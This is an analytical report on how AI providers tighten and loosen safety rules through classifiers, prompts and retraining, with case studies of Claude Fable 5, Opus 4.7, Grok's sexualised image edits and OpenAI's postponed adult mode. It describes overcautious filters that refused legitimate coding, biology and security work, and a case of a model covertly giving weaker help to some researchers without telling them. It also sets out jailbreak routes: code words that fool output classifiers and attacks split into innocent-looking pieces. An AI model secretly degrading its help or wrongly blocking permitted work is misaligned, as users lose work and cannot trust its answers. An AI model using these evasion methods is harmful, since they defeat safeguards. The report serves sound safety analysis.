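Choosing the threshold takes more work. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe how Anthropic set thresholds for classifiers that guard against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Anthropic tried many combinations of thresholds and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks without exceeding fixed limits on false positives, meaning harmless requests that the system blocks. The classifiers could add at most half a percentage point to the false-positive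 rate on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and at most 5 points on a set of harmless requests that sound harmful. For single questions, the limit was 5 per cent.

Without such limits, a strict setting can make a product almost unusable. An early version of Anthropic's system, whose design and thresholds put safety first, refused about 44 per cent of traffic on Claude.ai.

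Changing a classifier's threshold can make an existing rule stricter or looser, but it can't add a new one. A classifier trained to recognise chemical weapons gives no useful score to a fake review of a kettle. Moving the threshold also affects every borderline case with the same score, including those the policy change didn't cover.

### Classifiers that read the policy

A conventional classifier learns a rule indirectly, from thousands of labelled examples, so the provider must retrain it when the rule changes. In October 2025 OpenAI released two models that take a written policy along with the content to check, and return a decision with their reasoning (*Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, 2025). To ban fake customer posts, for example, a developer can change the text of the policy without retraining the model.

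A provider has to turn each rule into a short set of instructions and test it, rather than simply paste in its whole usage policy. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends including instructions, definitions, criteria for what does and doesn't break the rule, and four to six short borderline examples. The models can handle policies of about 10,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), but early tests suggested that 400 to 600 tokens work best. Adding more policies to the same prompt slightly lowers accuracy.

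OpenAI has done some of this work for developers. In March 2026, three months after adding principles for teenagers to its Model Spec, it released policies written as prompts, covering six risks to teenagers, including dangerous challenges and age-restricted goods. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Releases Prompt-Based Safety Policies For Teens* (2026) notes that OpenAI intended them as a starting point and that they don't show the full extent of its internal policies.

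OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which each case involved several policies and a model had to be right about all of them. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model got 46.3 per cent of cases right and the smaller one 43.6 per cent. GPT-5 Thinking scored 43.2 per cent, and Safety Reasoner, the internal tool on which OpenAI based the gpt-oss-safeguard models, scored 52.2 per cent. A model can score low on this test even if it is usually right about each policy. If there were ten policies and the errors were independent, a model that was just under 93 per cent accurate on each would score about 46 per cent.

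On two public collections of labelled text, the gpt-oss-safeguard models had F1 scores between 79 and 83 per cent. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged items that really break the rule, with recall, the share of violations that the classifier flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

OpenAI doesn't report false-positive rates, and F1 alone isn't enough to calculate them. Suppose precision and recall are both 83 per cent. The classifier then wrongly flags about 2 per cent of harmless items if one item in ten breaks the rule, and 17 per cent if half do. Either rate would be far too high for a classifier that could block any conversation, since violations make up a tiny share of real traffic.

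In *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) trained a smaller model to do the same job. They wrote about 500 rules by hand, such as "Do not give discounts", used language models to expand them to 5,000, and combined these into 40,000 policies with simulated conversations. They tested the model on 543 conversations with rules it hadn't seen in training.

DynaGuard's F1 score was 73.1 per cent, against 60.7 per cent for the general-purpose model it is based on. LlamaGuard 3, a classifier trained on fixed categories of harm, scored 13.1 per cent even though the researchers gave it the new rules as an extra category. This is good evidence that training on many different policies helps a model apply new ones. DynaGuard still scored 72.5 per cent when it gave its verdict without first writing out its reasoning.

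Reasoning about every message is slow and expensive. OpenAI says that safety reasoning took up to 16 per cent of total computing power in some of its launches. It therefore uses small, fast classifiers to pick out content in certain areas, such as biology and self-harm, and sends only that content to Safety Reasoner. A new rule can cover content that these classifiers don't detect. If none of them detects marketing, the fake customer posts will never reach Safety Reasoner, however well written the policy against them is.

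### Does a policy-reading classifier adapt at once?

OpenAI tells developers in its user guide that they can update policies "instantly". It says only that its own system, Safety Reasoner, lets it update policies in less time than retraining a classifier would take. A new policy text loads immediately, but the classifier's decisions don't always follow it.

Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, ran a test that closely resembles lifting a ban. They took conversations that broke a rule, then deleted that rule from the policy and left the others in place, so the correct verdict became "safe". DynaGuard switched to "safe" in only 36 per cent of cases. Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose model, switched in 64 per cent, or 82 per cent when it could reason first.

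When Li and colleagues deleted the whole policy, all three models mostly labelled everything safe. So DynaGuard did respond to whether there was a policy, but often not to the specific rule that mattered. Shuffling the rules also lowered its accuracy from 81.7 to 74.2 per cent, although the order didn't change the policy's meaning. Li and colleagues were promoting a rival classifier, and they didn't include gpt-oss-safeguard in the rule-deletion test. Still, the rule-deletion test is simple enough for a provider to repeat on its own classifier before it lifts a ban.

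*SingGuard* (2026), which presents another policy-reading classifier, addresses this problem through training data. It warns that putting a new policy in the prompt "does not guarantee that the model will adapt its judgment". Its developers therefore show the model the same content under different policies and determine the correct label for each policy, so that the model can't rely on having learned that certain content is always unsafe.

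Exceptions and unfamiliar terms make a policy harder for a model to apply. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,000 conversations, each with three policies of about 20 rules. The models had to name every rule that the conversation broke. GPT-5.5 did best, with a perfect list in 54.0 per cent of cases when the rules stood alone, 35.3 per cent when some rules modified others, and 12.9 per cent when the policy also used invented concepts. These scores understate how well a model would do at simply blocking or allowing a conversation. Real policies contain many exceptions, such as the one for authorised security testing, but they don't use invented concepts.

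The best evidence on a real rule change comes from Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network. In *Case as Judge*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 50,000 posts about conflict between men and women, which expert moderators sorted into four risk levels. A revised policy with new exemptions changed the correct label for 10,000 of the posts. The table gives average scores across the four levels.

| Method | Precision before | Precision after | Recall before | Recall after |
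|---|---|---|---|---|
| General model with the policy in its prompt | 49.8% | 45.9% | 49.8% | 46.1% |
| Model trained on labelled posts | 77.2% | 65.1% | 76.6% | 65.6% |
| CaseLaw, the researchers' own method | 84.6% | 82.9% | 83.9% | 82.8% |

The model that read the policy lost only about four points, but it was wrong about half the time under either policy. The trained model lost about twelve points and was still much more accurate than the other model. Lu and colleagues don't appear to have retrained it, and the size of the drop is consistent with this. If a model labels 77 per cent of posts correctly and a fifth of the correct labels change at random, it will still get about 62 per cent right, plus a few where its old mistakes happen to match the new labels.

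The outdated classifier's new errors fall almost entirely on the posts whose status has changed, which are the posts the revision was meant to affect. A provider looking only at the average score would miss this and could conclude that it should keep the outdated classifier for a while.

CaseLaw avoids both problems by comparing each post with a library of 40,000 labelled posts. It finds the 16 most similar and chooses a label by a vote among those that are similar enough. When the policy changes, moderators relabel posts in the library and nobody retrains a model. Lu and colleagues don't say how long the relabelling takes. If the changed posts were spread evenly, about 8,000 were in the library. At one minute per post, 20 moderators could relabel them in just under seven hours each. If they had to read the whole library to find them, they would need about 33 hours each. Only the company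 that developed the method has tested it on a real policy change, and only once.

### Classifiers trained on examples written from the rules

According to OpenAI, classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. Collecting such examples is slow and expensive, so Anthropic has language models write them.

As Sharma and colleagues explain, staff first write a list of harmful and harmless categories, which they call a constitution. (Anthropic uses the same word for a separate document about Claude's values and behaviour.) In the chemical weapons version, the harmful categories include buying and purifying restricted chemicals, and the harmless ones include school chemistry and common medicines. A language model without safety training then writes requests and answers for each category. Software translates them, rewords them and disguises them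 with known jailbreak techniques, while another process generates new attacks.

Anthropic uses the results, along with a pool of ordinary harmless conversations, to train two classifiers. One checks the user's request. The other checks the answer as the model writes it, predicting after every token how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. The system cuts off the answer the first time this prediction exceeds a threshold.

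The harmless categories matter as much as the harmful ones, because they teach the classifier what not to block. Anthropic expanded them after its early version refused so much traffic. In *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), an openly available classifier trained in a similar way, 48 per cent of the 1.26 million examples are harmless requests close to the boundary and 35 per cent are harmful. A provider that tightens a rule therefore has to produce many examples of what it still allows.

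Anthropic has greatly reduced the number of refusals since its first version:

| System | Subject | Refusals on real traffic | Extra computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | About 44% | Not reported |
| Improved version | The same subjects | About 1.74% | Not reported |
| Improved version | Chemical weapons only | 0.38 points more than without classifiers | 23.7% |
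| Successor, January 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 0.05% | A fortieth of an intermediate version's cost |

The classifiers for chemical weapons blocked more than 95 per cent of jailbreak attempts in automated tests, compared with 14 per cent for the model alone. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals.

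*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that fixes a weakness in how the first system checked answers. Attackers had found that they could tell the model to use code words, such as "food flavorings" for dangerous chemicals, so that the answer looked harmless on its own. The new classifier reads the answer together with the request, which is more effective but uses about 50 per cent more compute.

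To reduce the computing needed, the final system starts with a very light check that uses calculations the main model has already made, and passes only suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. It needs a fortieth of the computing used by the version that sent every exchange through the larger classifier. If the 23.7 per cent figure roughly applies to that version, the extra computing is now around 1 per cent.

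A refusal rate of 0.05 per cent is one conversation in 2,000. The rate of wrong refusals can't be higher than that across all traffic, but it may be much higher for chemists and biologists. If 1 per cent of conversations concerned chemistry and these accounted for all the refusals, the system would refuse one chemistry conversation in twenty. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable rise in refusals for chemistry questions with the earlier system.

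Neither group reports how long it takes to retrain a classifier after a rule change. Sharma and colleagues say they could adapt theirs "quickly" during development because nobody had to collect data by hand. Testing may take longer than training. Red-teamers, who are paid to attack the system, spent more than 1,700 hours testing the successor, which would take ten people working full time over four weeks. A provider can't repeat such a test after every small revision, so it has to decide which changes justify one.

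Retraining can also make a classifier vulnerable to an old attack even if it improves overall, so Sharma and colleagues recommend checking each new version against such attacks. Installation can go wrong too. During their red-teaming, an error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

If a new classifier causes trouble, the provider can restore the old one without changing the main model. Because the classifiers are separate from the model, changes to them also affect developers who use a fixed snapshot, as with the update to Fable's biology safeguards.

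### Training the model itself

Further training changes what the model does even when no filter intervenes. It can teach the model to answer part of a request, suggest a lawful alternative or ask what the user intends, whereas a classifier mostly blocks or reroutes requests. But further training is slow, and its effects are hard to confine to the new rule.

Part of the delay comes from preparing examples, because staff have to decide how the model should handle difficult cases and produce conversations that show this. They then train the model and test the rest of its behavior. Training also changes how the model responds to similar requests, as with the cheerful posts about kettles. OpenAI acknowledges that a model can give the right answers in training "for unintended reasons" and then behave differently in new situations.

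The effect of training can also be too narrow. A model trained to refuse requests for fake customer posts using only English examples might still write one in Spanish. When Sharma and colleagues trained models on successful attacks, the improvement didn't reliably carry over from ordinary text to computer code.

Old refusals are a particular problem when a provider loosens a rule. Staff can delete a sentence from a system prompt, but a refusal learned in training is spread across the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. The provider has to train the model to answer requests it previously learned to decline, without weakening refusals that should stay. DynaGuard's behaviour after Li and colleagues deleted a rule suggests how persistent trained behaviour can be, though DynaGuard is a small classifier and not a chatbot.

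OpenAI has tried to reduce these problems with deliberative alignment, which teaches a reasoning model the text of the safety policies and trains it to reason about how they apply before it answers. A model that has learned that the rule concerns invented customers has less need to rely on how a request looks. OpenAI says this works significantly better than its earlier safety training, but also calls such techniques "not a complete solution". Deliberative alignment doesn't remove the delay either, because the model learns a particular version of the policy and generally needs more training when a rule changes. gpt-oss-safeguard, by contrast, receives the policy with each request.

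More recently, researchers have trained models on large amounts of text about the principles behind the rules. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) describes a set of training texts that Claude Opus 5 wrote and scored using Claude's constitution, which has 39 sections and about 34,000 tokens. The researchers made a second set in almost the same way from an invented handbook on careful work, which contains no ethics and doesn't mention AI. Comparing the two sets lets them separate the effect of the constitution's values from the effect of training on this kind of text.

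An adapter is a small set of weights that developers can add to a model without changing the rest, so a provider could remove a faulty one fairly easily. The provider would still have to generate new texts when the principles changed. For some of the material, the process uses only the relevant section of the constitution, which might limit how much the provider has to regenerate after a small revision, but the stories draw on the full text.

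The closest thing to a published timetable is OpenAI's aim of keeping its Model Spec no more than about three months ahead of the model. If OpenAI meets this aim, a new passage in the Spec would affect the model's behaviour within that time. But the aim is not a measurement of how long the change takes, and it is weak evidence of how soon a model follows a new usage policy.

### Waiting for a new model

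A provider can also wait until its next model to apply a rule change. The provider then avoids retraining a model it will soon replace, and can include the new rule throughout the next model's training. But users get the new refusals together with changes in ability, tone and price, and people outside the company can't easily tell whether the new rule caused a particular refusal. If the rule turns out badly, going back to the old model means giving up the new model's improvements.

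A new model also makes it uncertain whether the old rules still fit, because nobody yet knows how people will use it. OpenAI says it often starts with stricter policies and uses more compute for safety reasoning, then adjusts the policies as it learns about the risks. It can do this only because the layer that reads the policy is quicker to change than the model. Similarly, a classifier can enforce a new ban until the model has been trained to follow it. The provider then has to decide whether to remove the classifier, which will produce false positives for as long as it runs.

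### The layers compared

Providers have published very little about how long these changes take, so the estimates below are rough. They assume that the provider has already written the rule and tests the change before release.

| Layer | Measured time | Estimate for a new rule | How precisely it targets the rule | What else it disturbs | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account enforcement | None published | Minutes to days, depending on review | Well for patterns of use, but after the event | All of the account's legitimate requests | Restore access |
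| System prompt | 16 hours from Grok's faulty update to shutdown | Minutes to load; hours to days with tests | As precise as the wording, if the model follows it | Potentially every conversation | Restore the old text |
| Classifier threshold | None published | Minutes to change; hours to days with tests | Poorly; it can't express a new rule | All borderline cases with the same score | Restore the old number |
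| Policy-reading classifier | None published | Hours to days | Fairly well for new bans; less reliably for lifted ones | Other rules in the same prompt; speed and cost | Restore the old policy |
| Retrained classifier | None published | Days to weeks | Well, with enough harmless examples near the line | Similar harmless requests; resistance to old attacks | Reinstall the old classifier |
| Further training | None published | Weeks to months; OpenAI's aim implies up to three months | Unevenly | Similar requests, tone and other habits | Return to the earlier version |
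| New model | Less than a week from release to withdrawal of an o4-mini snapshot | Months | Well in principle, but hard to isolate | Almost everything | Return to the old model and lose its successor's improvements |

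## What haste and delay have cost

Anthropic spent much of 2026 tightening refusals quickly and loosening them afterwards, mostly by changing the classifiers around its models. These changes are the best record of the problems haste causes, because Anthropic published dates, reasons and some measurements, although the changes didn't follow a new usage policy. The evidence on delay comes from two other companies. xAI was slow to stop people using Grok to undress strangers in photographs, and OpenAI repeatedly postponed the erotica it had promised to adult users.

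### Opus 4.7 and the complaints on GitHub

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 with new classifiers that block requests for prohibited or high-risk cybersecurity work. A week earlier it had announced that it would limit access to a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, because its hacking ability posed risks. Anthropic said it would test the safeguards needed to release models like Mythos Preview broadly on less capable models first, starting with Opus 4.7.

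Trying an unproven filter on a weaker model makes sense, since a harmful request that slips through gets less capable help. But the trial did not protect users from wrong refusals. Opus 4.7 was on general sale, so customers discovered the filter's mistakes while trying to work.

Many users complained on GitHub, where developers store code and report faults. Reports of wrongful blocks in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, rose from a few a month to more than 30 in April. SC Media's *Anthropic's Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints*, which summarises reporting by The Register, lists blocked prompts in Russian, cybersecurity course material and structural biology work. Some users with an approved exemption for security work said it had no effect when they used the API.

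Thirty complaints are weak evidence of how often the filter was wrong. The number of complaints depends on three things:

complaints = sessions × share wrongly blocked × share of wrong blocks that users report

If the number of sessions doubles, the share wrongly blocked doubles, and press coverage makes annoyed users two and a half times as likely to file a report, complaints rise tenfold although the filter is only twice as bad. The rise on GitHub also began in October 2025, six months before Opus 4.7 came out, so the new filter can't have caused all of it. Nobody files a fault report when the system helps with something it should have declined, so complaints can't show whether the filter was worth having.

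A reply on the support forum of Cursor, a code editor that offers models from several companies, is somewhat better evidence. The reply, in the thread *Opus 4.7 is unusable. every request blocked by anthropic usage policy*, says the error came from Anthropic and that Opus 4.7 had noticeably stricter filters than Opus 4.6. It adds that Cursor was seeing many false positives on legitimate code. Cursor passes on requests from many customers, so it can see whether a problem affects more than one of them. But the reply doesn't give a rate of false positives, and it advised switching to another model.

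### Fable 5: release sooner, narrow later

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with much broader filters, which covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competitor. Flagged requests, including most of those about biology and chemistry, went to Claude Opus 4.8.

Anthropic said it had made the filters too broad so that it could release Fable both safely and quickly. It later added that waiting for more precise filters would have delayed general access by "weeks or months". So programmers and lawyers got the new model in June, while biologists had to wait.

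The plan is easier to defend for a new model than for one that people already rely on. A biologist whose questions wrongly fell back to Opus 4.8 on 9 June missed an improvement but still got answers from the same model as the day before. If Anthropic had put the same filter on Opus 4.8 itself, it would have disrupted work that had been going well.

Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in less than 5 per cent of sessions on average. That figure presumably includes some sessions that deserved a fallback, so it isn't a false-positive rate. Specialists in the filtered subjects would have met far more fallbacks than the average user. According to longform.social, a security expert who tried Fable at launch found that the system sent routine defensive tasks to Opus 4.8, which suggests that the filter was detecting the subject of security more than signs of an attack. Even Andrej Karpathy, an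 AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

In return, Anthropic got strong resistance to misuse. Outsiders spent over 1,000 hours in a paid search for weaknesses without finding a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks a range of harmful behaviour, though the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. The breadth of the filters probably helped. If a filter also blocks many harmless requests similar to the dangerous ones, an attacker who gets slightly past it reaches only harmless material.

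### The limits that users couldn't see

Under one group of safeguards, Fable kept answering when it detected work on building frontier language models, but gave less effective help and didn't tell the user. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes the original wording of the system card, the safety document that Anthropic publishes with a model. The card lists the methods as modifying the prompt, steering the model's internal calculations and adding small sets of trained weights. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations.

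The limits affect a small share of all traffic, but they could affect a much larger share of some organisations' requests. If the affected 0.03 per cent of traffic came from 0.1 per cent of organisations, and those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, the limits would affect about 30 per cent of their requests. These organisations probably send much more than average. At ten times the average, the share would be 3 per cent, and a research group would still run into the limits every day.

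Researchers reacted immediately, and *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports two distinct objections. Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, objected mainly to losing access "in an under the table fashion". Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected to the restriction itself, because Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, said the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety was a cover for monopoly.

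Anthropic ended the secrecy within two days. The 11 June changelog entry in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 records that these requests now trigger a fallback to an Opus model, and the company said users would see a notice every time. A spokesperson apologised for "the wrong tradeoff".

The company's explanation, which the software developer Willison (2026) quotes in full in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, is about speed. The company argued that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible one can be narrower, so Anthropic could release it quickly "with very few false positives".

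An attacker who learns which requests the system blocks can indeed reword them until one gets through, as Anthropic's own automated attacker does. But the filters on cyberattacks and biological weapons can be probed the same way, with stakes at least as high, and Anthropic made those visible from the start. The difference was that it had made those filters robust but hadn't yet done so for this one.

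Secrecy also made the claim about false positives impossible to check. A user who gets a visible fallback can report a mistake, but one who gets a mediocre answer about training infrastructure may conclude that the model is bad at the subject, or may build on the answer. An outside monitor that counts refusals, as AI Watchman does, would have recorded these replies as normal answers.

The reversal addressed Lambert's objection about secrecy but not Howard's, since the restriction stayed. Anthropic defends the restriction as a way to avoid speeding up developers who might build equally risky systems without equivalent safeguards. Willison welcomed the change but said dropping this category of refusals entirely would be much better. The same spokesperson warned that, with the restriction now visible, users might see more false positives while Anthropic refined the classifiers.

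### Nineteen days offline and a stricter filter

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order barred access for foreign nationals and took effect immediately. Anthropic couldn't verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after 19 days.

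The government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon. They had found prompts that led Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then trained a classifier that blocks this technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but admitted that it also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

By Anthropic's own account, those extra wrong blocks gave users very little protection. Every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap one, and several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the report, although others can easily check the result. If the result is right, an attacker could have got the same help elsewhere, and the stricter filter mainly restored confidence in Fable's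 safeguards. That confidence was valuable to the company and its customers, since the alternative may have been a longer shutdown, but the filter also left some users without help with debugging.

The episode also weakens the case for waiting until a government or newspaper finds a gap. Anthropic trained, tested and agreed on the new classifier in about two and a half weeks, while its best product was offline. A company under that pressure has little reason to spend another two weeks reducing false positives.

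### Narrowing the filters

Anthropic began to loosen the biology filter 59 days after the launch. It announced on 7 August that an update had reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85 per cent in testing across its products. Over several weeks, staff had added detailed exceptions for harmless uses to the classifier's constitution, sought comments from internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier. Users could expect far fewer interruptions when they asked about lab results or symptoms. The filter still covered virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Fable remained unsuitable for professional drug development.

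Most of those questions were nowhere near dangerous. In June, a person trying to understand a blood test lost access to the strongest model because Anthropic hadn't yet trained its classifier to distinguish that question from weapons research. The delay was tolerable because the person still got an answer from Opus. Two months of outright refusals would have been much harder to justify.

Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September. MacRumors (2026) reported that Claude Code users should see around 60 per cent fewer cybersecurity false positives. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* reported roughly 60 per cent fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for some users. The two measures differ because interventions include correct blocks.

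Anthropic changed the rule and the classifier together, so a drop in interventions would not by itself show that the classifier had become more accurate. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 explains that the model may now look for vulnerabilities in source code for any user, while the classifier still blocks the same search in compiled programs, where attackers are more likely to need it. Suppose Fable 5 blocked 100 coding sessions: 50 for finding flaws in source code, 40 by mistake and 10 because they were attacks. If Anthropic permits the first group and changes nothing else, interventions fall by half, but the classifier is no more accurate.

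There is good evidence that accuracy improved too. Anthropic sampled real security-related traffic and used a language model to pick out sessions that were purely defensive, such as patching known flaws or responding to an attack. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5, though still more than Opus 5. Anthropic says it kept a wider safety margin because the new model is better at hacking.

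By then Anthropic had also lost some goodwill over the mistaken blocks. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between different providers' models, told Axios that customers wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

### Do more harmful requests now get through?

A fall in fallbacks doesn't show whether the filter still stops dangerous requests. Suppose the old biology filter diverted 10,000 requests, of which 10 were dangerous, and the new one diverts 1,500. The new filter may still stop all 10, or it may let 5 through, and the reduction would be 85 per cent in both cases. The filter exists to stop the dangerous requests, but they are too few to affect the percentage.

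For biology, Anthropic said only that it had verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, without giving a rate. "Generally" could mean 99.9 per cent or 90 per cent, and the difference matters a great deal for a weapon that could kill thousands of people. Publishing the rate might help attackers a little, but that is probably not a decisive objection, since Anthropic has published detection rates for earlier classifiers.

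The evidence on cybersecurity is much better:

| Test of Fable 5.1 | Result | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's set of harmful cyber requests | The classifiers reached the top of the scale | A test at its ceiling can't show small differences between versions |
| Automated attacker with 400 attempts per run | About as robust as Fable 5 | Anthropic designed both the tasks and the attacker |
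| Trajectory Labs, about 74 hours and 6,500 requests | No working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone | Testers got four exploits by combining it with a weaker model |
| 10a Labs, more than 6,700 prompts | Nothing that could serve as a weapon | Many prompts were automated |
| Gray Swan, 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions | Useful answers to two dual-use questions and no harmful ones | Zero in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to 3 per cent |

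Given these results, a large increase in successful cyberattacks through Fable is unlikely. The most plausible remaining route is the one in the Trajectory Labs test, where testers split an attack into innocent-looking pieces, such as a bug fix with its test or a small utility, and never told Fable what the pieces were for. In three of the four successful cases, a weaker model assembled the exploit from Fable's material, and in the fourth it wrote the part that aimed the attack at its target. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well without Fable's help. A broader filter could hardly stop this without also blocking many ordinary bug fixes.

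Outside these specialist areas, the model itself became somewhat more likely to give harmful responses when it had no system prompt. Anthropic tests its models, without the classifiers, on plainly harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. With no system prompt, the share of harmless responses fell from 96.94 per cent for Fable 5 to 94.67 per cent for Fable 5.1. The share of harmful responses rose by about three quarters, well outside the test's margins of error. On Claude.ai, where the system prompt adds safety instructions, the two models gave harmless responses at almost identical rates, 99.54 and 99.53 per cent.

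Some of those failures were mild. The grading was deliberately strict, and the model often discouraged drug use but gave more practical detail than the graders allowed. In one case it declined to state a dose for an injection but explained how to inject more safely, which many doctors would consider good advice. Still, users get the less careful answers when an app's developer writes no safety instructions.

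Wrong refusals fell on Claude.ai, where Fable 5 declined 0.59 per cent of harmless requests on sensitive subjects and Fable 5.1 declined 0.34 per cent. Harmful answers did not measurably increase there. They did increase over the plain API, where wrong refusals were already close to zero. A single percentage about fallbacks does not show these differences.

### A reported rollback at OpenAI

OpenAI may have had a shorter episode of the same kind, but the account comes from a single developer's blog. In *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis*, Vaughan writes that on 9 July 2026 OpenAI changed the instructions for Guardian, a model that reviews the actions of the company's coding agent, Codex, before they run. Vaughan says Guardian then began treating ordinary uploads of code to private repositories as data theft, and that OpenAI restored the old instructions on 13 July.

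Vaughan quotes a release note about "rolling back a prompting regression". If the quotation is accurate, it supports the claim that there was a rollback but not the story about blocked uploads, because "prompting regression" could describe many problems. Vaughan also links the episode to at least ten complaints since April about flagged accounts and hidden answers. Those complaints concern a separate classifier for cybersecurity risks, and some predate the July update by months, so they aren't evidence of what the update did.

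The reported timing is at least plausible, since a provider can restore old instructions quickly.

### Grok's images of real people

When a provider is slow to stop a serious harm, the damage can grow very quickly. In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok to edit photographs of real people, mostly women, to show them in bikinis, in underwear or nearly naked. A new button let users edit any picture on the site, and the results often appeared in public replies to the person in the photograph.

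The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, or roughly 270,000 a day. It took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok had posted on X in those 11 days, sorted them with the help of an AI tool, and found that about 65 per cent were sexualised. The New York Times made a more conservative estimate of 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, or 200,000 a day.

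The gap between the two estimates must come mainly from what each group counted, since the centre included men and children and the newspaper set out to be cautious. Sampling error is too small to explain it, because the margin of error on 65 per cent is less than one percentage point with a sample of 20,000. Neither estimate measures how many of the people pictured had consented. Some users were editing pictures of themselves, and some of the original photographs were already revealing.

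The centre also estimated that about 23,000 of the images appeared to show children. This estimate is based on around 100 images in the sample, so sampling error gives a range of roughly 18,000 to 28,000. That range doesn't account for any mistakes in judging age.

Counting from 29 December, the restrictions and the official responses came in this order:

| Date | Days elapsed | Event |
|---|---|---|
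| 9 January | 11 | X limits image requests in replies to Grok to paying subscribers |
| 10 and 11 January | 12 and 13 | Indonesia and then Malaysia temporarily block Grok |
| 12 January | 14 | Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opens a formal investigation into X |
| 14 January | 16 | X announces that the Grok account will no longer edit real people into revealing clothing, for any user; California's attorney general opens an investigation |
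| 26 January | 28 | The European Commission opens a formal investigation |

The first restriction reduced the number of people who could make the images in public replies, but paying customers still could, and free users could still reach the image tools by other routes. The British prime minister's office called the restriction insulting to victims. The second restriction addressed the behaviour itself, but only for the Grok account on X. In tests that Reuters published in early February, the separate Grok chatbot still produced sexualised images for most of the reporters' prompts, even when they said the person pictured hadn't agreed.

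Only part of this was policy lag. xAI's rules already banned pornographic depictions of real people and any sexualisation of children, so the system should have refused to make many of the images from the beginning. It is less clear whether the old rules covered images of adults in bikinis, a question the announcement of 14 January settled.

A crude block would have done unusually little harm here. By the centre's figures, about 1.6 million of the 4.6 million images weren't sexualised, so switching the tool off altogether would have stopped about one other image for every two sexualised ones. In election questions to Claude, legitimate conversations outnumber violations by hundreds to one. People who wanted to make harmless edits, such as putting a hat on a friend, could also have waited a fortnight for a better filter, while the women in the sexualised pictures couldn't get them back once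 others had copied them.

### OpenAI's postponed adult content

OpenAI has been slow to loosen its rule against erotica. Users had asked for a "grown-up mode", and when OpenAI revised the Model Spec in February 2025, it said it was exploring ways to let adults generate erotica and gore in suitable contexts. But it kept the default rule, with exceptions for purposes such as medicine and education.

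On 14 October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults in December, once the company had introduced age checks more fully. In December Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's consumer products, moved the launch to the first quarter of 2026 because the company wanted to improve its system for predicting a user's age. OpenAI began rolling out that system in January. In early March it postponed the launch again without setting a new date, and said improvements to the model's intelligence and personality mattered to more users. Later that month the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the plan indefinitely after staff and investors raised concerns about the effects of sexualised chatbots.

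The company's reasons changed over time. It postponed the change in December because a safeguard wasn't ready. That was a good reason to wait, because loosening the policy was safe only if the system could tell adults from children. The Wall Street Journal reported that the age-prediction system had at one stage classified about 12 per cent of minors as adults. At that rate, ChatGPT would treat 120,000 of every million teenage users as adults. The March postponement was about the company's priorities, and the final decision seems to have been about whether to offer the product at all.

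Adults who wanted erotica lost something during those months, but nobody appears to have measured how much. Novelists had to write their own sex scenes or use another company's model. This was not policy lag in the strict sense, because OpenAI never put the looser rule into force. The company's avoidable mistake was announcing a launch month before its age check worked. Users came to expect content that the model still refused, and OpenAI had a deadline it could meet only by letting the check mistake more children for adults.

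### Should tightening be faster than loosening?

A good argument for adding refusals faster than removing them is that someone who is wrongly refused can usually ask again next month or use another tool, while a harmful answer may be impossible to take back. That argument is decisive for Grok's images and supports Anthropic's decision to start with a broad biology filter.

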